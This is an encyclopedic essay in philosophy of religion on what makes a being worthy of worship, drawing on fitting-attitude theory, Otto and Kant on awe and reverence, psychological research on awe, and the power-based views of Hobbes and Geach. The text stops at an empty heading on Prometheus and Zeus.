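# Worthiness of worship: whether reverence toward an overwhelming power is fitting

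## Worship, worthiness and fitting attitudes

A being is worthy of worship if its properties make worship the right response to it. Most theists believe that God is necessarily worthy of worship. Philosophers of religion ask whether great power, moral perfection or having created the worshipper would be enough to make a being worthy of worship, and whether anything could be. This question is separate from whether God exists. An atheist can hold that a perfectly good creator would have deserved worship if one had existed, and someone convinced that the world has a maker can still wonder why anyone should worship it.

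The philosophical literature on worship is small, although worship is a central religious practice. James Rachels argued in 1971 that worship conflicts with moral autonomy, and a debate followed, but Bayne and Nagasawa still found in *The grounds of worship* (2006) that philosophers had said remarkably little about worship. Segal and Lebens cite this neglect as a key motive for the research project behind *The Philosophy of Worship*, a collection they introduce in *Worship* (2025). Several of the views below come from that collection.

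### Rank and honour

Before the middle of the twelfth century, the English word "worship", or an Old English predecessor closer to "worthship", meant having high rank, or having or deserving honour. It could also mean other people's respectful recognition of that rank or honour. The religious sense came later, in Middle English. Robert Adams, in *Monotheism, Worship, and the Good* (2025), takes this history from the Oxford English Dictionary and sees it as one instance of a broader pattern, in which people have commonly pictured their relation to gods, and eventually to God, on the model of their relation to a chieftain, a king or an emperor.

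Adams thinks that much of this model does not suit the God of monotheism. Kings and dictators insist on flattery because their subjects can kill them, and quite often have. Nobody can get rid of an omnipotent God, so he has no such reason to crave deference, and he does not need presents either. Adams quotes a psalm in which God says that if he were hungry he would not mention it, since the whole world is his. Yet the picture of lord and underling survived, on Adams's account, until about the start of the eighteenth century. Descartes, for example, wrote that human beings have no right to complain that God left them liable to error, because God's power over the universe is absolute and free.

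The old word for worship covered both holding a high position and deserving honour, which a philosopher has to keep apart. A conqueror may hold a high position without deserving honour. Whether a being is worthy of worship depends on what it deserves, however high its position.

"Worship" now also names an event, such as a Friday, Saturday or Sunday service. Adams describes the services at the Episcopal cathedral he attended in Trenton, New Jersey, where ministers read the Bible and preach to the congregation, and members greet one another with a handshake or an embrace. Much of this is directed at the people present as much as at God. He suggests that the purpose of such a service is communion with God, or simply relating well to God. Philosophers who write about worthiness usually use the word more narrowly, for what a person thinks, feels and does toward the being she worships.

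### A cluster of attitudes

Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that worship can be reduced to simpler notions, so they describe its features and the beliefs that usually accompany it. They note that worship takes an object rather than a proposition. A person believes that it is raining but worships Zeus, and she can worship him even though he does not exist. Worshippers typically believe that the being they worship is morally superior to them and more powerful in some respect. It need not have power over them, only a power they lack.

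Bayne and Nagasawa say the emotions that accompany these beliefs include awe, reverence (which they describe as a form of humility and respect) and, in many traditions, love. Wonder and admiration give worship an aesthetic side, and Bayne and Nagasawa quote an earlier book in which Adams called admiration "the soul of worship". The remaining attitudes are numinous, meaning that they concern the holy. In the fullest form of worship, the worshipper takes the object to be holy or sacred, perhaps without having a concept of holiness, much as someone can be afraid without a concept of the fearsome.

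Bayne and Nagasawa do not think it is easy to say which of these elements are essential, and they call worship "something of a cluster concept". Central cases have all the elements, and the further a case is from the centre, the less clear it is whether the word still applies. They illustrate this with some odd examples.

A person who worships the devil presumably does not regard him as her moral superior, so either worship does not require a belief in moral superiority or devil "worship" is not, strictly speaking, worship. Bayne and Nagasawa leave both possibilities open. There is good reason to do the same here, because if the definition of worship included a judgment of moral superiority, nobody could worship a power she knew to be wicked, and the definition would rule out the question of what is wrong with doing so without answering it.

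The Pythagoreans, followers of the Greek philosopher Pythagoras, are traditionally said to have worshipped numbers. Historians have doubts about this, and Bayne and Nagasawa also doubt it on philosophical grounds. Someone might find numbers mysterious, beautiful and even awe-inspiring, but it is hard to see how she could take toward them the moral and emotional attitudes found in central cases of worship. Bayne and Nagasawa suggest that perhaps a person can worship only what she regards as an agent. Animists, who worship rocks and trees, fit this restriction because they regard the rocks and trees as agents of a kind. The restriction concerns how the worshipper conceives of the object, so she could still worship something she mistakenly regards as an agent.

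People also speak of hero-worship, as when they say a child worships an older brother or a fan worships a singer. The child or fan admires the other person and wants to be like them, but few would call the relationship religious.

Philosophers who define worship tend to build on one part of the cluster. Nicholas Wolterstorff defines it as acknowledging God's unsurpassable greatness in a stance of awed and grateful adoration. Aaron Smuts thinks it is most plausibly a species of love, Jason Lepojärvi identifies it with obedient love, and Rachels treats it as taking on a role. Richard Swinburne once defined it as showing respect to a person one acknowledges as lord of all, both in fact and by right. Because it includes "by right", his definition, unlike the others, implies that someone who bows to a usurper, believing that he rules everything but has no right to, does not worship him.

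As a working definition less strict than Swinburne's, worship can be defined as the combination of reverence, praise and submission that a person directs at a being she regards as far above her. This definition leaves open whether the being is above her in strength, goodness, holiness or authority, because disputes about worthiness concern that question.

### Worship and veneration

Admiration and respect are fairly easy to distinguish from worship because neither requires a person to put herself below anyone. She can admire the skill of someone she thinks beneath her in every other way, and she can respect an equal. Veneration is harder to distinguish because it does require her to do so, and the outward acts are often identical. An Orthodox Christian bows to Christ in worship and to the Virgin Mary in veneration. The difference matters because many traditions count the worship of anything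 but God as idolatry. In 730 the Byzantine emperor Leo III banned icons on the ground that making them was idolatrous, and Protestant reformers later raised similar complaints about images and saints.

Warmke and Warmke, in *Worship and Veneration*, consider several ways of distinguishing worship from veneration and reject each of them. The simplest is that bowing to God is worship and bowing to anyone else is veneration. But then idolatrous worship would be impossible, since nobody could worship the sun or a king. Nor could anyone merely venerate a divine being, although the disciples in the Gospels seem to have honoured Jesus for some time before they thought of him as divine.

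Beliefs about an object do not determine whether someone worships it. The Warmkes imagine a sailor who worships one god, Hedon, but bows to the sea-goddess Thalassa before a dangerous voyage, treating her as he would a very powerful foreign queen. He believes Thalassa is divine but does not worship her. Attitudes and feelings do not determine whether someone is worshipping either. People feel gratitude toward saints as well as toward God, and in the Orthodox service that opens Lent each person bows in repentance before every other. Some people worship in joy and others in fear or grief, so no single feeling distinguishes worship.

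Worship does not seem to be just a more intense form of veneration. Suppose that love comes in degrees from 1 to 100 and that worship begins at some point on the scale. If it begins at 100, hardly anyone has ever worshipped. If it begins lower, believers could seldom tell by introspection whether their love for a saint had become idolatry. A vague boundary would not account for St Anthony, the Egyptian hermit, who described how he grew from fearing God to loving him and was surely already worshipping during the years of fear.

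The Warmkes take their own answer from John of Damascus, an eighth-century monk who defended icons against Leo's ban. John wrote that Abraham and Jacob venerated various human beings without worshipping them, and he treated worship as one form of veneration. The Warmkes restate this using the philosophical terms "determinable", for a general property, and "determinate", for a more specific version of it. Navy is a determinate of blue. Whatever is navy is blue, but a thing can be blue in some other shade. Likewise, every act of worship is an act of veneration, but some acts of veneration are not worship, which explains why the two look so alike.

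Worship differs from other forms of veneration in its degree of submission. On the Warmkes' account, a person venerates someone when she subordinates herself to him in an act of devotion, meaning a heartfelt gift such as a bow, a sum of money or a word of thanks. She worships him when she subordinates herself absolutely. The Greek terms behind John's distinction between veneration and worship suggest a similar difference. *Proskynesis*, the term for veneration, means showing respect, often by bowing down, while *latreia*, the term for worship, means service, originally hired service and in religious texts service to a god.

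The account depends heavily on the word "absolutely", which the Warmkes explain in more than one way. Sometimes it means unqualified submission. At other times it means expressing that the other "sits at the highest rank along some dimension", as when someone thanks God as the source of everything that exists. The second reading looks too broad, because a devoted admirer who brings flowers to the greatest living pianist, and honours her as the greatest, would then be worshipping her. The first is closer to ordinary usage and makes submission central to worship, which will matter for Rachels's argument. On both readings, the worshipper need not think the object good, so devil worship counts as real worship.

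### What makes an attitude fitting

To call a being worthy of worship is to say that worship is a fitting attitude toward it. An attitude is fitting when its object has the feature that the attitude represents it as having. *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness* defines a fitting attitude as one that "gets things right with respect to its object". Fear fits a charging bull but not a moth. Admiration fits what is admirable, which is not simply whatever people admire. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that a lovable person is one who merits love, whether or not anybody loves her. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) describes an influential tradition that extends this idea to value as a whole, so that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some favourable attitude.

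Whether an attitude is fitting is easily confused with whether someone has good reason to have it, and a stock example shows the difference. Suppose a cruel, cowardly and stupid demon offers ten million pounds to anyone who sincerely admires it. A person who needs the money would have a strong reason to get herself to admire the demon, perhaps by taking a pill that produces admiration. If she does so, she may well have chosen wisely, but her admiration is mistaken because it presents the demon as excellent, and the demon is not. Doubling the reward would strengthen her reason to take the pill without making the demon any more admirable.

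Threats work in the same way. In one common version the demon will do something terrible to the world unless people admire it, and Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, notes that on the fitting-attitude view such a threat has no bearing on whether the admiration is fitting. Bad effects can also count against an attitude that fits its object. If people who desire happiness are less likely to find it, that would be a good reason not to desire it, as an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, but it would not show that happiness is undesirable. The wrong kind of reason problem is the task of separating these considerations from those that bear on fit. Some philosophers hold that the bribe is a reason only for wanting or trying to admire, not for admiration itself. Anyone who hopes to define value in terms of fitting attitudes needs a principled way to tell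 the two kinds of consideration apart, and Nye warns that without one the appeal to fit may explain very little. Philosophers can be more confident that the bribe does not make admiration fitting than in any theory of why.

The same test applies to worship. If a being promises paradise to those who worship it and torment to those who refuse, people have excellent reasons to try to worship it, but those reasons do not show that it is worthy of worship. That depends on whether it would merit worship without the promise and the threat.

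Worship combines several attitudes, and some of them may be fitting when others are not. Awe might fit a being of enormous power even if reverence, which responds to worth, does not. Showing that some strong response to such a being is fitting therefore does not show that worship is.

### Fitting, reasonable, obligatory

Whether a being is worthy of worship does not determine whether a person may or must worship it, because that also depends on the person's evidence and circumstances. Someone deceived by a fraud's faked miracles may reasonably revere him, given what she knows, even though her reverence is not fitting. A nurse who leaves a dying patient to pray may act wrongly even if the God she prays to deserves worship.

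Bayne and Nagasawa distinguish two claims about God that writers on worship seldom separate. The *reasonableness thesis* is that, necessarily, it is reasonable for us to worship God, while the *obligation thesis* is that, necessarily, it is obligatory. They give the example of Michelangelo's *David*, which someone can decline to admire without failing in any duty, even while granting that it is reasonable to admire it. Similarly, a person could grant that worshipping God is reasonable but deny that it is obligatory.

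Bayne and Nagasawa suspect that most theists would agree, if they considered it, that we are obliged to worship God. Swinburne calls worship obligatory, "the proper response of respect by man to his creator", and theists who identify sin with a failure to worship God have an obvious reason to agree with him. But God could be worthy of worship without our being obliged to worship him. Something can be worthy of love, respect, awe or admiration without every creature capable of that attitude being obliged to adopt it, and Bayne and Nagasawa see no reason why worship should be different. Anyone who believes in the obligation has to explain what produces it, and the grounds theists have proposed, such as God's excellence or God's having created us, need separate examination.

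Reasonableness in their sense is also a lower standard than fit. They allow that if a person reasonably thinks that God created her and that she has benefited from being created, it may be reasonable for her to worship God, even if philosophers are right that nobody can benefit from being created. Her beliefs would support her worship whether or not they are true, so this defence of the reasonableness thesis would leave open whether God is worthy of worship.

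*Owing God Worship* (2025) grants that we have good reasons to worship God, that God is worthy of worship, and even that worship is obligatory, but denies that we therefore owe it to God. An obligation need not be owed to the thing it concerns. Even if people ought to preserve the *David*, for example, they do not owe that to the statue. The chapter concludes that human beings do not by nature owe God worship, and that any such debt would depend on a special and contingent relationship between God and them. A being that is owed worship would seem to have a standing to demand it, which worthiness alone does not provide.

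All of this depends on what worship is. Salinger (2025), in *The Metaethics of Worship*, separates the constitutive question of what worship is from the normative question of what standards govern it, and argues that the standards depend on whether worship is primarily an attitude or an action. If it is mainly an attitude, like admiration, the natural standard is whether it fits its object. If it is mainly an action, such as bowing or taking off one's shoes, the ordinary standards for conduct apply, including its consequences and the duties it might breach. The obligation thesis sounds more natural if worship is an action, since people can bow at will but cannot revere at will.

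The split also explains some of the disagreement over definitions. Bayne and Nagasawa describe worship as an attitude with emotions near its centre. The Warmkes define acts of worship and conclude that no particular emotion is necessary. A prisoner who bows to a tyrant to save his family may be entirely justified, but his bowing doesn't make the tyrant any worthier of worship. On the Warmkes' account, the prisoner has not worshipped the tyrant even if he bowed in the prescribed manner, because an act of devotion has to be sincere.

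### The uniqueness thesis

Many monotheists also hold that God is the only appropriate object of worship, a claim Bayne and Nagasawa call the *uniqueness thesis*. They suspect that most monotheists would endorse it, and they cite the jealous God of Exodus. One might even use it to distinguish monotheists from polytheists, who worship many gods, and from henotheists, who devote themselves to one god without denying that others exist.

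Religious practice poses a problem for the thesis that only God is worthy of worship. Many theists venerate saints and angels, and if veneration is a kind of worship, or shades into it, these believers give creatures what, on this view, belongs to God alone. Bayne and Nagasawa wonder whether this explains the ambivalence about saints and angels in many branches of Christianity and Islam. Hero-worship poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

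A defender of the thesis might reply that people who speak of worshipping a saint or a brother use the word by analogy. The child's attitude resembles the devotee's in some ways, but it is a different attitude. Bayne and Nagasawa answer that the defender must then explain the difference, and in 2006 they knew of no satisfactory explanation. The defender might instead say that worship comes in degrees, so that a person may worship a saint provided that she subordinates this to her worship of God. Bayne and Nagasawa expect most classical theists to object that any worship of another being detracts from the worship of God. These theists may think of worship as a fixed quantity, so that whatever goes to a saint is lost to God, or as something without parts that nobody can divide between objects.

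The Warmkes' chapter is meant to answer this challenge, and it largely succeeds for saints. If worship requires absolute submission, a believer can bow to St Nicholas without worshipping him, and the uniqueness thesis becomes the claim that only God merits such submission. They leave polytheism open, which is a hard question for them because it is not obvious how anyone could submit absolutely to several gods whose commands might conflict.

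Their answer does not show that the thesis is true. An attitude fits its object because of what the object is like, so if some property makes God worthy of worship, any other being with that property would be worthy too. Defending the claim that only God is worthy of worship therefore requires a ground for worship that no other being could share.

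## Awe, fear and reverence

Overwhelming power is an obvious candidate for what makes a being worthy of worship, since people often bow down to it. But bowing can express fear or awe as well as reverence, and only reverence is a response to worth. People feel awe at what is vast and beyond their grasp, sometimes with fear, and they can feel it without approving of its object.

In *God and Moral Autonomy*, Rachels complains that the few philosophers who discuss worship usually describe it as bowing in silence before something awesome or terrifyingly mysterious. He replies that a person can be awed by a performance of *King Lear*, an eclipse, an earthquake or a favourite film star without worshipping any of them. Many people would probably call the Black Death terrifying and mysterious, but they have no inclination to worship it.

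These examples show that awe is not enough for worship, though it could still be part of it. Bayne and Nagasawa, who include awe among the emotions of worship, suggest that it might be a type of fear. If so, awe would only alert a worshipper to danger and give her no reason to think well of whatever awed her. According to the best-known account of religious awe, however, it is not ordinary fear.

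### Otto's numinous

In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), the German theologian Rudolf Otto holds that people generally use "holy" in a secondary sense, to mean "completely good". The philosopher Immanuel Kant, for example, calls a will holy if it always obeys the moral law out of duty. Otto thinks the Hebrew, Greek and Latin words for "holy" first referred to something else, which could be ethically neutral, and gained their moral meaning later. He sets aside the moral and conceptual parts of holiness and calls what remains the *numinous*, from the Latin *numen*, a divine power.

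Otto thinks no one can strictly define the numinous, because the state of mind in which people encounter it is unlike any other. He can only describe similar and contrasting experiences until the reader recognises it, and he asks anyone who cannot recall a moment of deep religious feeling to stop reading. This makes his account hard to test, because a sceptic who has felt only ordinary fear and wonder cannot easily check whether religious people feel something different in kind or the same emotions in a religious setting.

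Otto calls the object of the experience the *mysterium tremendum*, a mystery that makes people tremble. The trembling begins with what he calls awefulness, a dread that he thinks differs in kind from ordinary fear. His evidence comes from introspection. Ordinary fear can make the blood run cold, but only the uncanny makes the flesh creep. A person can be extremely frightened without any sense of the uncanny, while religious dread may be very slight. He concludes that ordinary fear, however intense, would not turn into this dread. Otto finds the same dread behind the biblical wrath of God, which in many Old Testament passages has no connection with anyone's moral conduct. He compares this wrath to stored-up electricity that discharges on whoever comes too close.

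The *tremendum* also includes overpoweringness, or majesty. When Abraham pleads with God to spare Sodom, he describes himself as dust and ashes. Otto calls this the "creature-feeling", a sense of being nothing beside something supreme. An earlier theologian, Friedrich Schleiermacher, had based religion on a feeling of absolute dependence, but Otto thinks a person first feels the presence of something outside her, and her sense of her own nothingness follows from that. She feels how low she stands beside it, and she doesn't have to think of it as her creator to feel this.

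Otto adds energy, the urgency and force that believers have in mind when they speak of a living God. He then turns from the trembling to the mystery. The numinous is mysterious, he argues, because it is "wholly other", so different in kind from human beings that the two have no common measure, and further knowledge would not remove the strangeness. People do not seriously call clockwork mysterious just because they cannot follow how it works.

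Otto argues that dread alone could have produced only rites of appeasement, and could not explain why worshippers seek out the numinous for its own sake. He concludes that the numinous must also fascinate people, with an attraction that ranges from the appeal of a ghost story to the bliss that mystics report.

A monster can be uncanny, overpowering, alien and alluring, so a being could have every property described so far and still be monstrous. Otto therefore adds a further element, the "august". He says that calling something transcendent only describes what sort of thing it is. Transcendence may abash people, but it cannot inspire respect. Fascination does concern value, but only the happiness that the numinous brings to the worshipper. The august is the value the numinous has in itself, and the numinous is owed homage because of it.

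Otto explicitly distinguishes awe at the holy from fear of a power so overwhelming that people can only obey it blindly. In the Book of Revelation, worshippers tell God that he is worthy to receive praise and power, and Otto takes them to be praising a might that also has the right to make the highest claim on them. Similarly, when Isaiah cries that he is a man of unclean lips, Otto takes him to be judging his own existence to be worth little beside something of supreme worth, not, at least at first, confessing to particular misdeeds.

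The august turns the experience into a judgment that can be right or wrong. Trembling at a being and longing for it are facts about the person, but to revere a being is to regard it as having a worth of its own, so reverence fits only if the being has that worth. Otto can therefore answer Rachels's example of the Black Death by saying that the plague lacked the august, without claiming that awe is always worship. He would probably add that the plague's terror and mystery were of the ordinary kind.

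Otto's answer does not show whether the worth a worshipper senses is real. He treats the value as objective, but he knows of it through feeling, and people can feel worth where there is none. A crowd at a dictator's rally, for example, may be sure it is in the presence of something august. Otto also insists that the august is not originally moral goodness, so even a correct perception of it would not by itself show that its object was good. Whether holiness of this sort could justify worship is a separate question.

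### Kant on might and dominion

More than a century earlier, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant had distinguished reverence for a great power from terror of it, but he did so differently. He defines might as power superior to great hindrances, and dominion as might that can also overcome the resistance of something that itself has might. He calls nature *dynamically sublime* when we judge it as a might that has no dominion over us. His examples include overhanging rocks, thunderclouds, volcanoes and hurricanes.

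Kant observes that someone can regard a thing, such as a hurricane, as fearful without being afraid of it. She imagines trying to resist it and sees that resistance would be futile. She has to be in a safe place to do this, because a person in real terror runs away and cannot judge anything. Once she has recognised her physical helplessness, she notices that she also has another kind of power, because her reason lets her regard property, health and even life as small when her highest principles are at stake. The storm can destroy her body, but it cannot make her bow down where those principles are concerned.

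Kant concludes that sublimity belongs to the mind and not to the storm, which we only loosely call sublime. He admits that, since we must be safe to feel it, one might suspect that the sublimity is no more serious than the danger. He replies that the pleasure comes from discovering a capacity, which we still have an obligation to develop and exercise.

God is a harder case for Kant, since people also see God in tempests and earthquakes. Prostration looks like the proper response, because it would be foolish and presumptuous to imagine our minds superior to God's might, but Kant denies that the idea of a sublime God requires it. A man who is afraid because he knows he has offended a just and irresistible will cannot admire divine greatness, which takes calm reflection and free judgment. He can admire it only when he is conscious that his disposition is upright and accords with God's will.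 The righteous man, Kant says, "fears God without being afraid of Him".

Kant uses this contrast to separate religion from superstition. Superstition produces dread of an all-powerful being to whose will the terrified person is subject, and it does so without giving that being due honour. Its results are begging for favours and empty flattery, where religion would produce a good life. What inspires deep respect for God is not the mere display of might in nature. It depends on our ability to judge that might without fear. (Kant's claim elsewhere that kneeling is contrary to human dignity is a further and more disputable step.)

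The psychological part of this argument, that dread excludes admiration, is probably too strong. A recruit may both fear and admire a formidable general. But the argument about honour does not need the psychological claim. Even when dread and admiration occur together, the dread concerns what the being can do to the frightened person, and only the admiration concerns what the being is like, so a person who flatters a power out of dread only appears to honour it.

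Otto and Kant agree that reverence differs from terror but disagree about what awe reveals. Otto thinks it reveals the worth of something outside the self and reduces the self to nothing, while Kant thinks the awe we feel at nature shows us a worth in ourselves. If Kant is right, a mountain may prompt reverence without being a fitting object of it.

### The psychology of awe

Psychologists have mostly studied awe without asking whether it fits its object. In *Awe and the Experience of the Sublime*, Arcangeli, Sperduti and colleagues (2020) observe that the things that elicit awe closely match what Kant and Edmund Burke called sublime. They distinguish seven ways the two experiences could be related, so this match does not settle whether awe and the experience of the sublime are the same.

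Most psychologists start from Keltner and Haidt's (2003) account in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*. Keltner and Haidt argue that all clear cases of awe involve two appraisals. The person perceives something vast, and she needs to revise her understanding because she cannot fit the experience into it. They call this second appraisal a need for accommodation. Five further appraisals explain why awe can feel pleasant in one case and unpleasant in another: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Virtue, like the other four, is not required for awe, so on this account a person can feel full-blown awe at something in which she sees no goodness.

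Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The dark side of the sublime*, tested whether there is a more negative variety of awe, which people feel toward vast and complex things that threaten them. In one experiment with 603 participants, as Fradera (2017) describes it, an ominous video of swirling tornadoes left viewers with lower wellbeing than either a neutral video or one that inspired positive awe. A later study, *Facilitative effect of awe on cooperation*, reports from Gordon's work and other research that negative awe is more closely associated with fear and anxiety than positive awe is. People who feel it also think they have less personal control and the situation has more.

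These findings do not show that threat-based awe is a kind of fear. Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, argue that it is a mixed emotion, not a negative subtype of awe. This view helps explain some of the ratings in *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, which compared experiences of threat-awe and positive awe. Threat ratings averaged 6.25 for threat-awe and a clearly lower 4.93 for positive awe, though positive awe still involved some threat. Ratings of *ifu*, a Japanese word for awe that includes dread, were 7.66 and 6.74 respectively. An HEC Paris article on a 2024 cross-cultural study adds that awe does not feel the same to everyone, and that the view of it as purely uplifting may be the exception.

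In the same comparison, nature was the source of 184 of the 244 experiences of threat-awe and 159 of the 242 experiences of positive awe. Another person was the source of only 36 and 22, respectively. Religious experiences accounted for 8 and 18, a statistically significant difference, although the study cautions against relying on such small counts. Negami, in a thesis on awe and architecture, notes that most psychological research uses images of nature to evoke awe. Conclusions about awe toward a powerful agent, the case that matters most for worship, therefore rest on rather little evidence.

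*Small but still Significant* (Edwards and colleagues, 2025) bears on Otto's claim that awe reduces the self to nothing. It reports four experiments in which people rated the size and significance of the self and the world before and after an experience of awe or a control experience. Awe made people feel smaller but did not make them feel insignificant. Their sense of significance generally rose in every condition, including the controls, so the rise was not an effect of awe. This is closer to Kant than to Otto, since participants could feel small without thinking that they mattered less. Otto would probably answer that the experiments did not study the creature-feeling, which he says is very different from the littleness people feel on other occasions. That reply protects his account, but it also means that experiments of this sort cannot test it.

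Ratings like these cannot show that awe is fitting, but they can show how little the feeling proves about its object. Awe's good effects do not show that its object is good either, since negative awe can increase concern for other people and willingness to help them, according to research cited in the cooperation study. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Dacher Keltner agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that awe leads people to fall under the spell of awful people, and said that feelings of awe were at work in the Manson murders and the Rwandan genocide. This was an expert's remark, not an experimental finding, but one clear case would be enough to show that people can feel awe toward those who deserve no reverence.

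### Four overwhelming powers

Fear fits an earthquake while the ground is shaking, but not once the danger has passed. Awe may still fit afterwards, when a survivor thinks about the force that moved a whole landscape. Reverence does not fit at either time if the earthquake is only a movement of rock. Someone who believed that a god had sent it could revere the god. Her reverence would fit only if the god existed and had the worth she attributed to him, and the size of the earthquake would not give him that worth.

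Plague shows the difference between fear and awe more clearly. In the fourteenth century nobody understood the Black Death, and its scale was hard to take in. Modern medicine can explain it as a bacterial infection, which removes much of the mystery, but an untreated case is still extremely dangerous. Fear of plague is therefore still fitting, while awe at the unknown is not, though awe at the number of deaths may be. Plague also shows why even great danger does not call for the kind of submission involved in worship. People can isolate the sick or flee, but there is nobody to submit to.

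A conquering army has commanders who can give orders and accept a surrender. The people of a defeated city have reason to fear it and may feel awe. They may also have excellent reasons to kneel, as a prisoner might when bowing to a tyrant, but winning a battle does not give the victors greater worth. Some soldiers may deserve admiration for their courage. Kant thought that people feel a special reverence for the soldier because he is not daunted by danger, and that civilised people also expect him to show gentleness and sympathy. That reverence is for character, so a brave soldier on the losing side would merit it as much as one on the winning side.

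Suppose that a giant as strong as a whole army arrives and holds back a flood. It asks for nothing and is exceptionally kind. People might still reasonably fear its clumsiness, but fear will fit less as they come to know its character. Awe fits its size and strength, and if its goodness is far greater than theirs, reverence fits too. If the giant shrank to ordinary height but kept its character, there would be just as much to revere but less to be in awe of, unless its goodness were itself too vast for people to grasp. If it instead stayed enormous and became cruel, awe would still fit and fear would fit much better than before, but it would no longer have the goodness that made reverence fit.

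The giant's strength is relevant to its goodness, because a weak creature could not have held back the flood, and people may be more grateful to a being that can do more for them. But the strength counts in its favour only because of how the giant uses it. On the Warmkes' account, revering the giant is also not the same as worshipping it, since people can look up to it humbly without submitting to it absolutely. Fear fits what is dangerous and awe fits what is vast, whether or not the object has any worth. Reverence does require worth, so power alone could make it fitting only if being supremely powerful were itself a way of being greater in worth. Thomas Hobbes and Peter Geach both tied what people owe to God to his power.

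## Power as a ground of worship

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the twentieth-century British Catholic philosopher Peter Geach came close to treating supreme power as enough to make a being worthy of worship. Hobbes held that God's power gives him the right to rule, and Geach held that that power makes it insane to defy him.

### Hobbes on God's right to rule

In the chapter *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that God's right to reign over human beings, and to punish those who break his laws, comes from his "irresistible power". He rejects the reasons believers often give for obeying God, which are that God made them or has been good to them.

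Hobbes holds that people who live under no government each have a right to everything, including a right to reign over everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so for safety people give it up and agree to set up a sovereign who will rule and defend them. If one of them had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason to give up his right and could have ruled the others as he saw fit. Hobbes thinks God has such power, so his dominion needs no agreement, and he holds it "not as Creator and gracious; but as omnipotent".

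Hobbes holds that God's right to afflict people comes from his power, and he accepts the harsh consequence that God may make innocent people suffer. In his view, only sin deserves punishment, but God could justly have afflicted Adam even if Adam had never sinned, just as he afflicts animals, which cannot sin.

For Hobbes, a natural right is a liberty, so anyone who has a right to do something does no wrong by doing it. Every human being started with the same right to reign as God, who differs only in having the power to use it. God's right to reign therefore cannot explain why he deserves more reverence than anyone else. If Hobbes has an explanation, it is in his account of honour.

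### Hobbes on honour

In another chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Hobbes defines a person's power as his present means of obtaining some future good, and his worth as his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. An able general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace. To honour someone is to show that we value him highly. Praying to someone honours him because it shows that we think he can help us, and obeying, fearing and even flattering him do so for similar reasons.

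Hobbes thinks justice makes no difference to honour of this kind, because a great and difficult deed is a sign of power whether or not it is just. He therefore thinks the ancient poets honoured their gods when they described them committing rape and theft. He cites a Homeric hymn that praises Mercury for inventing music by noon and stealing Apollo's cattle before night on the day he was born.

Hobbes can answer the objection that reverence responds to worth and not to strength. If a being's worth is the value that others set on its power, they have reason to value an almighty being above everything else, and it needs no further quality to be worthy.

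Hobbes treats a person's worth as a price set by the buyer, but a price cannot be mistaken in the way that an attitude can. If the buyer determines worth, someone who sets a high value on a cruel and powerful being can be right or wrong only about how useful or dangerous it is. Hobbes distinguishes worth from "worthiness", which is fitness for some particular thing. The person worthiest of being a judge is the one with the qualities that judging well requires, whatever anyone would pay him. By that standard, a defender of power would have to show that power makes a being fit to receive worship, and Hobbes does not attempt this in his discussion of worthiness.

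When he turns to God, Hobbes broadens his definition of honour to an inward opinion of another's power and goodness. Goodness inspires love, while power inspires hope and fear. Worshippers praise God's goodness and magnify his power. Hobbes largely withdraws this apparent concession that power is not enough, because he holds that words such as "good", "just" and "holy", when applied to God, express people's admiration and readiness to obey and do not describe him. In his view, natural reason can discover nothing about God's nature, and people who argue over God's attributes only dishonour him.

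Hobbes treats worship largely as a code of conduct toward the strong. He says the rules for worshipping God are those that reason gives the weak for dealing with the more powerful, "in hope of benefit, for fear of damage", or in thanks for past favours. Earlier, in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), he similarly defined reverence as the belief that someone has the power to do us both good and harm but does not want to harm us. By this definition, a prisoner could revere a guard who had taken a liking to him, even if the guard beat everyone else.

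### Geach on defying God

Like Hobbes, Geach (1969) is writing about obedience, and worship comes in only at the end of *The Moral Law and the Law of God*. He tries to answer an argument that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. According to this argument, if what God commands is wrong, his command gives people no moral reason to obey, although disobeying may be dangerous. If what he commands is right, it would have been right without the command. Either way, God seems to have no essential place in morality.

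Geach grants that people know some moral truths without knowing anything about God. They know that lying is bad, for example, and can use this knowledge to test supposed revelations, because nobody could trust a revelation from a deity that had no objection to lying. But he thinks they need knowledge of God to see that certain acts are so bad that nobody may ever do them, however much good would result.

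Geach holds that the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants and cannot get if he does the act. He rejects appeals to duty for its own sake because a totalitarian state can train people to feel that almost anything is their duty. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, he argues that people need virtues such as courage much as they need their sight. But this need does not rule out a single lie to prevent a disaster, because someone can always ask whether the liar's integrity matters more than the lives of everyone else.

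Geach thinks that God's law closes this gap. If God governs people by commands, he must have made them known. Everyone can know by reason that lying is generally undesirable, and people are bad judges of when to make exceptions for themselves. Geach concludes that God announces an absolute prohibition through this knowledge. People can receive the announcement without knowing that it comes from God, just as a driver can learn the city's rule from a No Parking notice that he thinks a neighbour put up.

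Geach calls it "an insane question" to ask why one should obey God's law. He compares defying God to trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on one's whole business and knows about the cheating, or to an axe trying to cut the hand that wields it. In his view, every good and evil reaches people through God's providence, so nobody can gain a good or avoid an evil, for himself or for others, by disobeying. Nothing weighs against obedience, so the prohibition has no exceptions. Geach does not try to prove that such a God exists, only that someone who believes in one can rationally live by a different moral code from someone who does not.

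Geach expects critics to call his attitude "plain power-worship", and he replies, "So it is". But he says that he worships the supreme power, and that this is wholly different from cringing before earthly powers. A dictator, he argues, is not even an unsuccessful rival to God, because he can threaten any affliction but only God can bring it about. People who fully understand this will fear God so much that they stop fearing anyone else. Geach's example is Eleazar, a Jewish scribe in the Second Book of Maccabees, who chose martyrdom over breaking God's law even though he expected nothing after death but the underworld.

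### Prometheus and Zeus

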